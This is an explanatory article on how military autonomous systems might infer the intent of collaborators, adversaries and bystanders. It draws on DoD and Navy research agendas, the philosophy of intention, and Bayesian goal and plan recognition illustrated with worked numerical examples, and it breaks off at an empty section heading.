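# Autonomous systems that work alongside people: understanding the intent of collaborators, adversaries and bystanders

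## The research problems and where they were set out

An autonomous system is a machine that, once it has a task, chooses among courses of action without step-by-step human direction. Examples include a drone that replans its route when a storm closes in and a ground vehicle that finds its own way through a wood behind a squad of soldiers. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Many military autonomous systems are not weapons, and instead carry supplies, map terrain or watch a road. The distinction matters less than it seems to, though, because an unarmed surveillance drone that labels a man in a field as hostile may lead someone else to fire on him.

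In human-machine teaming, people and autonomous systems share a task, and each must adjust to what the other does. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey written partly by US Army researchers, defines it more loosely, as a partnership that pursues a shared objective through interaction and communication. The mutual adjustment is the demanding part. A drone that an operator steers by joystick is a tool, but if the drone picks the route while the operator picks what to look at, each has to anticipate the other, and a bad guess by either can spoil the task.

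Armed forces have a practical reason to want machines that can understand intent. The Defense Science Board, a committee that independently advises the head of the US Department of Defense (DoD), found in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that most unmanned systems seemed to need at least two people per vehicle. An operator put in charge of many vehicles runs out of attention, which the MIT Media Lab describes as the "fan-out" problem. A machine that could work out what its operator wants would need less attention.

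### How autonomous is an autonomous system?

Sources disagree about how much independence "autonomy" implies. Chen and colleagues define it as self-determination and operation without human intervention. *DoD Priorities for Autonomy Research and Development* (Stone, 2011), a briefing by the Air Force scientist who then led the Pentagon's steering council on autonomy, keeps a person in the definition. In it, the system makes choices and "has the human's proxy for those decisions", and policy and operational needs set the balance between human and system. The Defense Science Board allowed still less independence, defining autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within programmed boundaries, self-governing.

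The board objected mainly to "levels of autonomy", the practice of ranking machines on a scale. *Autonomy PSC Roadmap* (Junker, 2011), a briefing by Stone's predecessor at the steering council, gives a typical scale, using the example of a robot that meets an obstacle. At a low level, the robot crashes into the obstacle. At a higher level, it notes the obstacle and takes another route. Near the top, when no route is open, it explores uncharted ground and makes a new map.

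The Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that a mission consists of many functions running at once, and that the split between person and computer differs from one function to the next and shifts as the mission goes on. A drone can hold its course on its own while a person examines every frame of its video, so no single level describes the whole drone. The engineer Thomas Sheridan had devised his levels to describe who was doing what at a given moment, but developers had used them as a development plan. The board blamed that plan for brittle designs, which work in expected conditions but fail outside them, leaving the military services to fill the gaps with extra staff. It wanted designers to write down instead which functions belong to the person and which to the computer, for each phase of a mission and each kind of user, from vehicle operator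 to mission commander.

The board's argument rested on a stronger claim, that "all autonomous systems are joint human-machine cognitive systems". This is partly true by definition. The board's report includes the "taskable agent", a machine to which a person hands a whole mission before turning to other work until it returns. Such a machine counts as part of a joint system even while nobody is watching it. The board also wanted to speed adoption, and worried that images of computers taking uncontrolled action were putting military leaders off. Its claim is good advice to designers, but much weaker evidence of how much influence a person has at the moment of decision, which is the subject of the later debate over meaningful human control.

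### Three groups of people in one street

A collaborator is a teammate, operator or commander on the machine's own side. An adversary opposes that side and may try to mislead the machine. A bystander is present but takes no part in the task or the fighting. All three can be in the same street, and a person can move from one group to another. A driver who pulls over to watch a convoy stops being a bystander when he phones its position to someone who means to attack it, even though nothing about his car changes.

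The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy and Marine Corps, described predictive intent analysis as a way to identify other people as "peers, competitors or bystanders" and to forecast what they will do, in an account of research on human-machine interaction in Australia. On that description, the machine infers which group a person belongs to as part of the same inference that forecasts their actions, so both results can be wrong for the same reasons.

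The groups also differ in what happens after the machine makes a mistake. A teammate who notices that it has misread an order will repeat the order. An adversary who notices a misreading will exploit it. A bystander may not know the machine is there, and so may be unable to correct it.

### The lists, from 2011 to 2026

In autumn 2011, Stone told a defence-industry conference that the Pentagon wanted "intent-understanding relative to team members, adversaries and bystanders". This wording, which is the source of the three-group list, was a single bullet on a slide and included no method or measure of success. The next column listed perception and comprehension, then assessment and planning "in uncertain and unstructured environments", with common-sense reasoning, abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation for what one sees) and planning with partial goals as examples.

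Stone grouped these together because autonomy is useful only when conditions change. According to the briefing, automation and autonomy converge when the mission and surroundings are fixed, since engineers can write the right response in advance. That June, Junker had similarly complained that existing unmanned vehicles followed rules, could support fairly simple missions and did not work well in complex, uncertain, dynamic environments. The Department of Defense's 2012 web page *Autonomy* described even the next generation of systems as "still too fragile" for such environments. In the best case on Junker's chart of how machines should support people, the system "understands human intent" and the person only has to define the mission.

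The Defense Science Board instead divided the work into six technical areas: perception, planning, learning, human-robot interaction, natural language understanding and multi-agent coordination, which means spreading one task over several robots, programs or people. Intent is not a separate area, but parts of it fall under several of the six. Under human-robot interaction, for instance, the board wanted people and machines to be able to predict each other and to share the same goals and information. It described the places where most unmanned vehicles must operate as unstructured and dynamic, where "both cooperative and hostile agents abound". That description covers collaborators and adversaries but leaves out bystanders.

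The wording changed in a similar way at the Office of Naval Research. Its page *Autonomy and Unmanned Systems*, which a web archive captured in February 2013, lists the objective "understanding intent and recognizing deception" without specifying whose intent. For perception, the office wanted automated processing that turns sensor data into information and then into "actionable understanding". It also wanted "dynamically changing levels of autonomy", although the board had advised against thinking in levels a few months earlier.

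Two years later, the Office of Naval Research's *Naval S&T Strategy* (2015) kept these objectives almost word for word. Its additions cover topics such as ground traffic, combining sensor data from several vehicles, and very small robots. The strategy's autonomy objectives do not include "uncertain environments" or the three groups named in Stone's briefing (team members, adversaries and bystanders). The nearest entries are "reasoning and learning" and "scalable planning and re-planning".

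The change of wording has a cost. Deception is what adversaries do, so a list that pairs intent with deception steers research towards adversaries. The Pentagon's research portfolio of March 2015 shows the same tilt. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, reported $149 million for autonomy research in the President's budget for that fiscal year, in four areas:

- machine perception, reasoning and intelligence
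- interaction and collaboration between humans and autonomous systems
- teams of autonomous systems that can grow in size
- testing and verification

Bornstein listed recognizing deception and "understanding commander's intent" among the hard problems of interaction. Commander's intent is a short statement of purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation. The list has no entry for bystanders. Civilians come up under the teaming of machines, where vehicles must be able to move through "crowded military & civilian areas", which treats bystanders more or less as a navigation problem.

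The target date for commander's intent also seems to have slipped. Junker's timetable called for timely operational decisions based on it by 2016, but in 2015 Bornstein placed awareness of it in the far term. The two goals differ slightly, since people could make the decisions Junker had in mind, but a reader of Bornstein's briefing would not have expected the capability within a year.

The Office of Naval Research's *Science of Autonomy* programme still seeks work on these problems. Its current call for proposals covers learning, reasoning and decision-making in "unstructured, dynamic and uncertain environments", perception joined to decisions, and two-way communication and comprehension between people and machines. It also covers missions that last much longer than their starting information stays true. Two neighbouring programmes at the same office mention intent. The one on cognitive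 science seeks communication that is sensitive to the "needs, goals and intentions" of operators and teammates, and the one on machine learning and reasoning lists inferring intentions alongside scene understanding and activity recognition.

Some of this continuity comes from the same people staying involved. Marc Steinberg, the contact for *Science of Autonomy*, was the Navy's member of the steering council when Stone gave the 2011 briefing, and Bornstein sat on it for the Army. A heading that lasts fifteen years is therefore poor evidence that nobody has made progress under it, since funders keep their headings even as the work advances.

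### The gap that has narrowed: talking to the machine

One problem listed in 2012, instructing unmanned systems in natural language, has clearly progressed since then. At the time, the Defense Science Board knew of no unmanned system that accepted such instructions, and operators used joysticks, menus and map coordinates. Language technology could handle only a limited vocabulary and a small set of commands. The board cited Apple's Siri and a Microsoft system for controlling a car's phone and music as examples of the commercial state of the art.

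In April 2025 the Army Research Laboratory's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* reported robots that understand and respond to natural language. The laboratory's researchers had demonstrated real-time two-way exchanges between people and robots. They had also combined generative AI with robots for battle damage assessment, so that a robot can tell a soldier in ordinary language what it has observed.

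This removes an obstacle to understanding collaborators but does not solve the problem. The Defense Science Board had pointed out that human language is ambiguous, and that a listener must use context to infer what the speaker means. A robot that can parse "keep an eye on the road" still has to work out which road, what to watch for, and whether the order stands once the squad has moved on. The gain is also mostly limited to collaborators. Adversaries do not explain their plans to the machine, and a bystander willing to explain may speak another language or be out of earshot.

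### A stranger walks towards a patrol

Work on intent, uncertain surroundings and perception is hard to separate in a case that a developer described in Route Fifty's *Can autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019). Someone with no hostile intent wanders into a US patrol and does not respond to a warning, perhaps because they are deaf or the place is noisy. The team then tries another method. It might put a laser on the ground to confirm that the person can see it, or play a popping sound. The developer suggested that combatants and non-combatants may respond differently to the sound, but gave no results to support this. The aim is to give the soldier more information before any decision to shoot. The Office of Naval Research apparently meant something similar by the "stimulation of suspect entities", a phrase it used in both *Autonomy and Unmanned Systems* and the 2015 strategy.

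In the intent problem, the sensors have recorded a person who kept walking after a warning. Both an attacker and a deaf person would do that, and more footage of the same walk would do little to tell them apart. The team needs the two to behave differently, so it uses the laser.

The laser helps only if the machine can detect that the person glanced down at the spot, at a distance and perhaps at dusk. If it misses the glance, it will record someone who noticed and hesitated as someone who ignored two warnings. It also has to measure the surroundings, because someone who doesn't react to a shout beside a running generator is less likely to have heard it than someone in an empty lane.

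Meanwhile the person is getting closer, and somebody must choose between another probe and some other step. Stone's briefing has a grid that sorts such situations by whether the system knows what is going on and whether it knows the proper response. The patrol starts in the square where the situation is unclear but the response would be obvious once it was diagnosed, because soldiers know what to do about both a lost farmer and an attack. But every probe takes time and changes the situation they are trying to diagnose. A popping sound may frighten a shopkeeper into running, and a camera will then record a person who fled when challenged.

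A mistake at any point in this circle can lead to mistakes at the others. A team that already suspects an attack will point the camera at the person's hands, and may never get a picture of the hearing aid. The developer who spoke to Route Fifty insisted that the machine would never do this on its own. It would supply the folder, and a soldier would have to interpret it while the person was still walking.

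## What intent is and what behaviour can show of it

The intent of a stranger approaching a soldier is what the stranger is committed to bringing about. This differs from what the stranger is doing, could do or will probably do next. A camera may give good evidence of all three without showing the stranger's intent.

Suppose a drone's heat camera picks up someone digging beside a road at two in the morning. The person may be a farmer opening a ditch because his turn to draw water from a shared canal comes at night. It may be a repair worker looking for a broken cable while there is little traffic. Or it may be someone laying a mine for a convoy due at dawn. All three would make the same digging movements.

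### From movement to intent

A camera records movement, such as a spade going down and up. Calling that movement "digging a hole" is already an interpretation, because someone killing a snake might move in much the same way. Even if the interpretation is correct, it does not establish what the hole is for.

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a person's reason for acting. Someone who knocked a cup off the table because a noise startled them can name a cause, but had no reason for doing it. Someone who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question.

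Whether an action is intentional depends on how one describes it. In Anscombe's main example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house's supply. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching page that reprints the passage, points out that the pump also clicks out a rhythm. If asked why he was tapping out that rhythm, the man could say he hadn't noticed. But he moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Each later description gives the intention behind the earlier ones.

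The digger's action has a series of this kind too. A mine-layer and a farmer both move the spade to make a hole, and the camera shows only these two steps. The mine-layer makes the hole to bury a mine and buries the mine to destroy a convoy, while the farmer makes the hole to let water through and save a crop.

Capability is easier to separate from intent than desire is. Anyone with a spade and a mine could lay the mine, but most people with a spade never will. People who intend something normally want it in some sense, but they can also want something without intending it. A villager who wants the convoy destroyed may have decided to do nothing about it. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) distinguishes desire from intention by what each requires of a rational person. Bratman could rationally want both to play basketball and to finish his paper that day, knowing that he couldn't do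 both, but he could not rationally intend both. People use intentions to coordinate what they do over time and with others, and they can't do that with intentions that are impossible to carry out together.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Bratman later described intentions as attitudes that control conduct, that people tend to keep without reconsidering, and that feed into their reasoning about how to achieve what they intend. A person committed to mining the road will come back the next night if rain stops the work, and will move if the convoy changes its route, whereas the farmer will keep digging where the ditch is. An observer can therefore learn more about intent from how behaviour changes with circumstances than from a single stretch of behaviour. Intent may also not show in behaviour at all, since a person can intend to do something next week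 and have taken no step towards it.

Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the older view that an intention is just a desire paired with a belief, rather than a separate attitude. The dispute matters less to someone watching the road than to philosophers, because if a strong desire and a belief about means can explain the same persistence, the observer should look for the same signs.

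Anscombe treated motive as broader than intention. "He killed my brother" is a motive that refers to a past event, whereas the intention it explains concerns what the person is doing now or means to bring about. Two people may lay mines with the same intent, one for revenge and the other for pay. A farmer whose brother died in an air strike may have a motive for revenge but no intention of taking it, which is a reason to be wary of any system that counts a grievance as a sign of intent.

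*Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, and an intention as a commitment to carrying out a plan. Bratman noted that "plan" in ordinary speech can mean either the steps themselves or the state of mind of someone who has adopted them. A soldier who clears mines knows the plan for laying one, but need not intend to carry it out.

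People also foresee results they do not intend. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces Bratman's case of two bombers. One bombs a school in order to terrorise the enemy's population. The other bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also destroy the school next door. Both know that children will die, but only the first needs their deaths for his plan to work. Similarly, a repair worker may know that a trench will delay a convoy without digging it for that reason.

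Cases of indifference are more disputed. Suppose the man at the pump knows about the poison and says he was only doing his job. By Anscombe's test, that answer doesn't make the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that he poisons the household intentionally, without intending the harm. A labourer hired to dig the hole, who suspects what it is for and digs anyway, is in much the same position. A system could correctly report that the hole is for a mine and still be wrong about the labourer's intent.

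### A definition for soldiers and robots

In *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Holder (2017) tried to define intent in a way engineers could use. Holder defined it as what the human wants the robot to do and, in certain circumstances, the robot's ability to infer the human's purpose and choose behaviour that fits. This definition combines an attitude of the soldier with a skill of the robot. Holder also uses "wants" where Bratman would use "is committed to". This difference matters little for orders, since a soldier who gives an order has normally committed to it.

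Holder then ranked seven types of behaviour by how much the robot has to interpret and how much it must already know:

1. **Basic commands.** The robot goes to a waypoint and watches, choosing only its path.
2. **Ambiguous references.** Told to go behind the parked car, it must work out which car, and behind from whose point of view.
3. **Performance conditions.** It must get somewhere undetected, and so has to reason about who could see it.
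4. **Determining the task.** Told to search some buildings for threats, it decides where to look and what counts as a threat.
5. **Adapting the task.** It breaks off for something more urgent, such as a casualty, or changes its role as the mission enters a new phase.
6. **Several humans.** It takes input from a whole team and decides whose request comes first.
7. **No consistent human input.** It has a mission-level goal and picks its own tasks for long periods.

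Holder thinks only the fourth and later types test intent, because in the first three the soldier has already told the robot what to do. This agrees with Bratman's account, in which commitment to an end shows when the means have to be chosen or changed. But the list is not strictly a ranking, because working with several humans is a separate complication that can arise at any level, as Holder acknowledged. The list also orders the types by how much a robot has to fill in, but provides no way to score whether it filled in the right thing.

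Holder deliberately left out enemy intent. The framework assumes that people and robots are on the same side, can question each other and can expect truthful answers. It also leaves out theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others, on the grounds that a robot doesn't need it to carry out a task. That may be right for a robot taking orders, but not in the roadside case, where the digger has given the machine no orders and may lie if questioned. It also matters a great deal there whether the digger believes a convoy is coming.

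### What each kind of system could correctly report

Researchers divide the reading of behaviour into several tasks. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, a review from the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano, describes activity recognition as labelling raw sensor data, goal recognition as inferring the aim behind a series of actions, and plan recognition as inferring both the aim and the steps towards it. A tracker does less than any of these, since it only follows where something is. Such systems could correctly report the following about the digger.

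| System | Typical input | A correct report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracker | Positions over time | One person has stayed at the edge of the road for twenty minutes |
| Activity recogniser | Video or other sensor data | The person is digging |
| Goal recogniser | Labelled actions and a list of possible goals | Of the goals on the list, laying a mine best explains these actions |
| Plan recogniser | Labelled actions and knowledge of possible plans | These actions match the opening steps of laying a mine, and the next would be to put an object in the hole |

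*Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) defines a goal recognition problem as a triple (Ξ, G, O), where Ξ is a theory of the domain, including which actions are possible and what they lead to, G is the set of potential goals, and O is the set of observations. A solution is a goal in G that fits O according to Ξ, so a goal missing from G cannot be recognised. The definition requires G to be exhaustive and its members mutually exclusive.

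Neither condition can be safely assumed at the roadside. If the engineers listed "repair" and "lay a mine" as possible goals but never thought of irrigation, the system cannot identify the farmer's goal, however much video it has. It has to choose between the two listed goals, and with no repair truck in view it will probably choose "lay a mine". Many plan recognisers have a similar weakness because they rely on a library of the plans and goals that the observed person may pursue, as *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes.

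A person can also pursue two goals at once. A worker might mend a culvert and leave a mine in it. Bratman described a player who aims at two video-game targets at once, knowing that the machines will let him hit only one. He hits one intentionally, but Bratman argued that he cannot have intended to hit it, because he would then have intended to hit the other too, and he knew he could not hit both. A mine-layer who prepares both sides of a fork, to use whichever the convoy takes, resembles that player, and a recogniser that must choose one of two exclusive goals would misdescribe him.

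The Bolzano review notes that goal recognition is often called "intent recognition", and that several researchers discourage this because people define "intent" so differently. A buyer who sees that name on a product therefore learns little about which task it performs. Even a perfect goal recogniser reports only which goal best fits the observed behaviour, so concluding that the person is committed to that goal requires a further inference.

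### Why behaviour leaves intent open

The difficulty would remain with better cameras and a longer list of goals. The argument runs as follows.

1. The same act can serve several different aims.
2. The observer sees only part of the act.
3. So what the observer sees will often fit more than one intent, and only background knowledge can decide between them.
4. A machine may lack the background knowledge that the case requires.
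5. So a machine may fail to identify a person's intent even when it has correctly recognised everything in view.

One act can serve several aims. The Bolzano review gives the example of lifting a leg, which may be part of a ballet or a fight. An observer who can wait can usually tell which aim it is. The farmer lets in water, the repair worker pulls up a cable, and the mine-layer lowers something into the hole. Even then, a repair worker may lower a length of pipe, which can look like a shell from a distance. The bigger problem is that anyone who wants to stop the mine from going in has to decide before seeing the act that would reveal the aim.

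Partial observation is normal in goal recognition. *What's the Context?*, a 2021 survey by Masters and Vered, identified 20 assumptions that researchers make when they build goal recognisers from a model of the domain. One default assumption is that some significant actions went unobserved. For example, the drone may arrive when the hole is half dug, after the van that dropped the digger off has gone.

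When several interpretations remain possible, the observer has to reason from effects back to possible causes. Kaminka (2024), in *Agent-Centered Plan and Goal Recognition*, calls this an abductive process, a type of reasoning listed in Stone's briefing. Which explanation is best depends on facts the image doesn't show, such as whether a canal runs beside this road, whether the road authority has sent out a crew, and how often people lay mines here. Bayesian methods can combine such facts with the camera's images, but someone has to supply those facts.

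The weak point of the argument is its claim that the machine lacks this knowledge, because that depends on the machine. Some language models are trained on a large share of what people have written, which includes text about irrigation at night. They are likely to lack local, current information, such as whose turn it is on this canal tonight.

A missing fact of that kind can mislead the machine as well as leave it undecided. Masters and Vered found that most goal recognisers assume the observer and the observed person share the same model of the world, including what each action costs. A recogniser can then infer the person's goal from what its own would be if it were doing the same thing. They warn that someone who acts sensibly by their own estimate of costs may look irrational to an observer whose estimate differs. To a system that doesn't know about water turns, digging in the dark is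 a needlessly hard way to open a ditch but a sensible way to hide a mine, so the farmer looks suspicious because he is following the local rules.

### Humans have the same problem

Humans never see intent directly either, but they often infer it correctly from behaviour. The Bolzano review describes recognising other people's actions and plans as something humans do naturally and with little effort. Anscombe similarly observed that a true description of what a man is doing is often also a true description of what he intends. Someone who is sitting and reading, for example, usually intends to read. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, objects that the way people find out about intentions need not reveal what intentions are. That is a fair objection to a theory of intention, but it doesn't change how often people infer intent correctly. If humans can do this so often,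 the fact that behaviour underdetermines intent can't rule it out for machines.

Humans can draw on a shared culture to understand each other's intent, and they can ask. Holder reviewed military research on what that research called implicit intent, the expectations, beliefs and values that people pick up from long experience in and out of the armed forces. Teams that have less implicit intent in common have to spell out more. Asking helps because people usually know what they intend without having to observe their own behaviour, though it helps less with a stranger and even less with an enemy.

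But shared culture and plain language do not guarantee that even colleagues will understand each other's intent. Holder describes an experiment by Shattuck (2000) in which battalion commanders wrote orders that stated their intent, and company commanders then had to respond when events made those orders out of date. The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases, and six of the 17 were poor matches. How long the officers had worked together made no significant difference. A participant at a US National Academies workshop on human-machine collaboration likewise warned that conveying intent between two human operators is still a challenge. Shattuck's experiment used deliberately awkward situations, so its results are compatible with people's everyday success at understanding intent. They suggest that much of that success comes from easy cases and from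 the chance to correct a misunderstanding.

The comparison also depends on which human the machine would replace. A neighbour who saw the digger would know whose ditch it was, or could walk over and ask. A drone operator watching from another continent may share no language with the digger and sees the same grainy picture as the machine. Because the same behaviour fits more than one intent, there is reason to doubt both the operator's judgement and the machine's. The operator's deserves more trust only to the extent that the operator knows something relevant that the machine does not.

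### When prediction is enough

A system can forecast what people will do without representing why they do it. A model trained on thousands of tracks recorded along this road might learn that people who stop at the verge for twenty minutes usually leave by the path they came on. It could be right about the farmer, the repair worker and the mine-layer because its prediction relies on what they have in common. High accuracy would therefore not show that the model could tell them apart.

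Conversely, an analyst who knows for certain that the digger means to mine the road may still predict the next movement badly, because the same intention can be carried out in different ways. The digger may hear the drone, go home and come back the next day by another route.

Anscombe separated prediction from intention by how people justify them. Speaks explains that a student who says "I am going to fail this exam" is making a prediction if the student justifies it by a string of earlier failures, but expressing an intention if the justification is a wish to annoy the student's parents.

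Anscombe also imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up the same. *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, an encyclopedia entry (Thompson, 1998), explains that when a list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. A movement predictor, like the detective's list, is built to match what a person does. An observer who wants to know what is on the shopper's list learns most from what the shopper puts back.

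For some purposes the detective's list is all a machine needs. Prediction is enough when the right response is the same whatever the person intends. A supply vehicle that has to avoid hitting the digger only needs to know where the digger will be over the next few seconds, and a convoy that can easily take another road may do so without finding out who is digging. Intent matters in deciding whether to shoot the digger, because shooting would be a terrible response to two of the three people who might be there. Rules of engagement that allow force against hostile intent require a threat, and a forecast of someone's position does not establish one.

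Prediction also becomes less reliable when the machine or its operators step in. If soldiers fire a flare over the road, tracks recorded on nights without flares are a poor guide to what happens next. But someone who knows that the farmer is trying to get water to a crop can reasonably guess that he will run and try to come back before his turn on the canal ends.

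## How a machine infers intent from what it observes

A planner starts with a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. Most methods for inferring intent reverse this process, starting with the actions and looking for the goal that would have led someone to choose them. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared this to vision, which works back from an image to the scene that produced it. They proposed inverse planning as an account of how people infer each other's goals, but a machine can use the same mathematics.

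For each goal on its list, the machine needs two numbers. One is the prior, the probability it gives the goal before taking the new observations into account. The other is the likelihood, the probability that someone pursuing that goal would have acted as this person did. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the goal once the observations are in:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

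The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The machine multiplies the two numbers for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so the results add up to one.

### A soldier with two destinations

Suppose a ground robot is following a soldier who may be heading for an aid post or a supply point, and it assigns each a probability of 50%. The soldier then takes three steps, each with a probability of 0.6 if the goal is the aid post and 0.4 if it is the supply point. The probability of all three steps is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 for the aid post and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 for the supply point. The priors are equal, so the posterior for the aid post is 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064), or about 77%. No single step is strong evidence, but together they raise the probability of the aid post from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%.

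Now suppose the engineers had also included taking cover as a possible goal, because there is a suitable wall on the way to the aid post. They give taking cover a prior of 0.2 and the other two goals 0.4 each. The three steps are as likely for someone running to the wall as for someone going to the aid post, so each step again has a probability of 0.6 if the soldier's goal is to take cover.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the three steps | Product | Posterior |
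| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aid post | 0.4 | 0.216 | 0.0864 | 56% |
| Supply point | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.0256 | 16% |
| Taking cover | 0.2 | 0.216 | 0.0432 | 28% |

The probability that the soldier is heading for the aid post has dropped from 77% to 56%, although the soldier made the same movements. The 77% was calculated correctly, but it assumed that the soldier had only two possible destinations, and the output doesn't show that assumption.

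Dividing by the total can hide worse problems. If each of the three steps had a probability of only 0.06 under one goal and 0.04 under the other, both goals would explain the behaviour very badly, but the posterior for the first goal would still be 77%. A designer can catch this by checking the size of the products before dividing. The check would not have helped with the wall, because the aid post explained the three steps well.

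A goal recogniser also needs a prior probability for each goal. Many recognisers treat all the listed goals as equally likely. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) describes a way to learn the priors by watching the same agent over repeated encounters and estimating which goals it tends to pursue. This suits a robot that works with the same squad every day. When the robot meets a stranger, it has no such record, so the prior has to rest on how common each goal is among people in general.

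Baker and colleagues also use the posterior to make forecasts, by averaging over the goals. In the two-goal case, the probability that the soldier's next step is another of the same kind is 0.77 × 0.6 + 0.23 × 0.4, or about 55%. So a robot can be fairly confident about where the soldier is going and still have little idea what the soldier's next step will be.

### How sensibly people are assumed to act

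The 0.6 and 0.4 in the example were arbitrary. In practice, engineers usually derive such numbers by assuming that a person's likelihood of choosing an action rises exponentially with how well it serves their goal. This assumption is called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality.

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

An action's value is usually the negative of the expected effort, such as time or distance, of reaching the goal that way, so easier routes have higher values. The parameter β sets how consistently the person picks the better action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so watching someone gives no information about where they are going. As β grows, the person almost always takes the best route, so a single step off the best route to a goal becomes strong evidence against that goal.

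The choice of β strongly affects the answer. Suppose the soldier can go left or right, and going left saves a minute on the way to the aid post but wastes a minute on the way to the supply point. With β at about 0.4 per minute, the probability that he goes left is the familiar 0.6 if he is heading for the aid post and 0.4 if he is heading for the supply point, and three steps to the left raise the probability that he is heading for the aid post to 77%. With β at 2, the probabilities of going left become 0.88 and 0.12, and the same three steps give 99.8%. The robot is more confident on the same evidence only because its designers assumed a more efficient soldier. Its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right, therefore depends on setting β from observations of people whose goals are known.

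Baker and colleagues tested how closely such models match human judgment. Sixteen people watched a dot move through a maze containing three goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each goal. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of four models. In a second experiment, sixteen people saw the whole path and judged which goal the dot had been heading for at an earlier point.

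| Model | Correlation with ratings made partway | Correlation with ratings made in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A final goal with possible subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Whichever goal the last move pointed to | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The most informative trials had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall, viewers rated the goal on the far side of the gap as less likely, because a dot heading there would have taken the short cut. If the dot then turned towards that goal, they switched to it at once. The model with changeable goals explained the turn as a change of mind. The fixed-goal model could only treat the detour as noise, so it fitted best with a low β, which made its inferences slow to change in response to any movement.

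The correlation of 0.97, though impressive, measures agreement with human guesses. Those guesses could not be right or wrong, because the experimenters had drawn the paths. A crude rule that used only the last move scored almost as high, because on most paths the last move was enough. The models also assumed that the dot could see the whole maze. A soldier who doesn't know about the gap will walk round the wall to reach any of the three goals. This version of inverse planning would count the detour as evidence about the soldier's goal, when it is evidence about what the soldier knows.

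### Letting a planner do the work

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the plan library that many recognisers rely on with a description of the available actions and a slightly modified planning program. The method accepted a goal if at least one optimal plan for it contained all the observed actions. A person who took one needless step, as people normally do, could therefore match no goal.

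The next year, Ramírez and Geffner fixed this in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* by replacing the yes-or-no test with a probability. For each goal, the planner runs twice, once to find the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and once to find the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If Δ is the first plan's cost minus the second's, the likelihood of the observations given that goal is 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

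Suppose the soldier turns into an alley. The aid post is ten minutes away through the alley and eleven by the best other route, so Δ is −1. The supply point is eleven minutes away through the alley and ten by the best other route, so Δ is +1. With β at 1, the likelihood of the turn is 0.73 if the soldier is heading for the aid post and 0.27 if the soldier is heading for the supply point. If the two destinations were equally likely before the turn, the posterior probability of the aid post is 73%.

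The 2010 method compares the best plan that contains the observed actions with the best plan that does not, which lets it separate goals that the 2009 method could not. If someone who can move only north, south, east or west first steps north, goals to the north-west, due north and north-east are all consistent with that step, and the 2009 method would have kept all three. The 2010 method ranks the goal due north highest, because someone going north-west or north-east could just as well have started by going west or east, whereas someone going due north had no equally good alternative. For simplicity, the method considers only the single best plan of each kind, which can skew its estimates. If four equally good plans lead to a goal and only one contains the observed actions, it gives those actions a likelihood of one half, when one quarter would be more reasonable.

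Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of planning problem, with two to twenty possible goals. In a delivery problem with about ten goals, the method ranked the true goal at the top in 90% of cases when given a tenth of the actions, though an average of 2.3 goals shared the top rank. With 30% of the actions, the true goal was always at the top and nearly always alone there. In a puzzle with twenty possible goals, an optimal planner took 20 to 35 minutes per problem on the computers of the time. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but it never ranked the true goal at the top when given a tenth of the actions, and did so in only 73% of cases when given all of them.

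Those results are good, but they come from problems in which the true goal was always on the list and each observed action was recorded correctly. Neither is guaranteed when a camera films a road at night.

The method also models one person acting in a world that doesn't react. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, warns that machines built on single-agent models treat other people's decisions as chance events. A machine that attributes an adversary's change of position to chance will not notice that the adversary has changed plans. The article recommends inverse game theory, which uses several agents' responses to one another to estimate what they want. A machine would also keep estimates of other agents' estimates, such as what an adversary knows about what the machine knows. Without these, it has little defence against deception.

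According to the article, most of this is feasible on modest onboard computers. The hard part is the estimates of estimates, which in theory go on forever, but the article cites studies suggesting that the later layers may matter little. The article presents a framework rather than a trial, so its claim of feasibility is still untested. The framework covers teammates, commanders and adversaries, with non-combatants only as a possible extension.

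### When the goal is more than a destination

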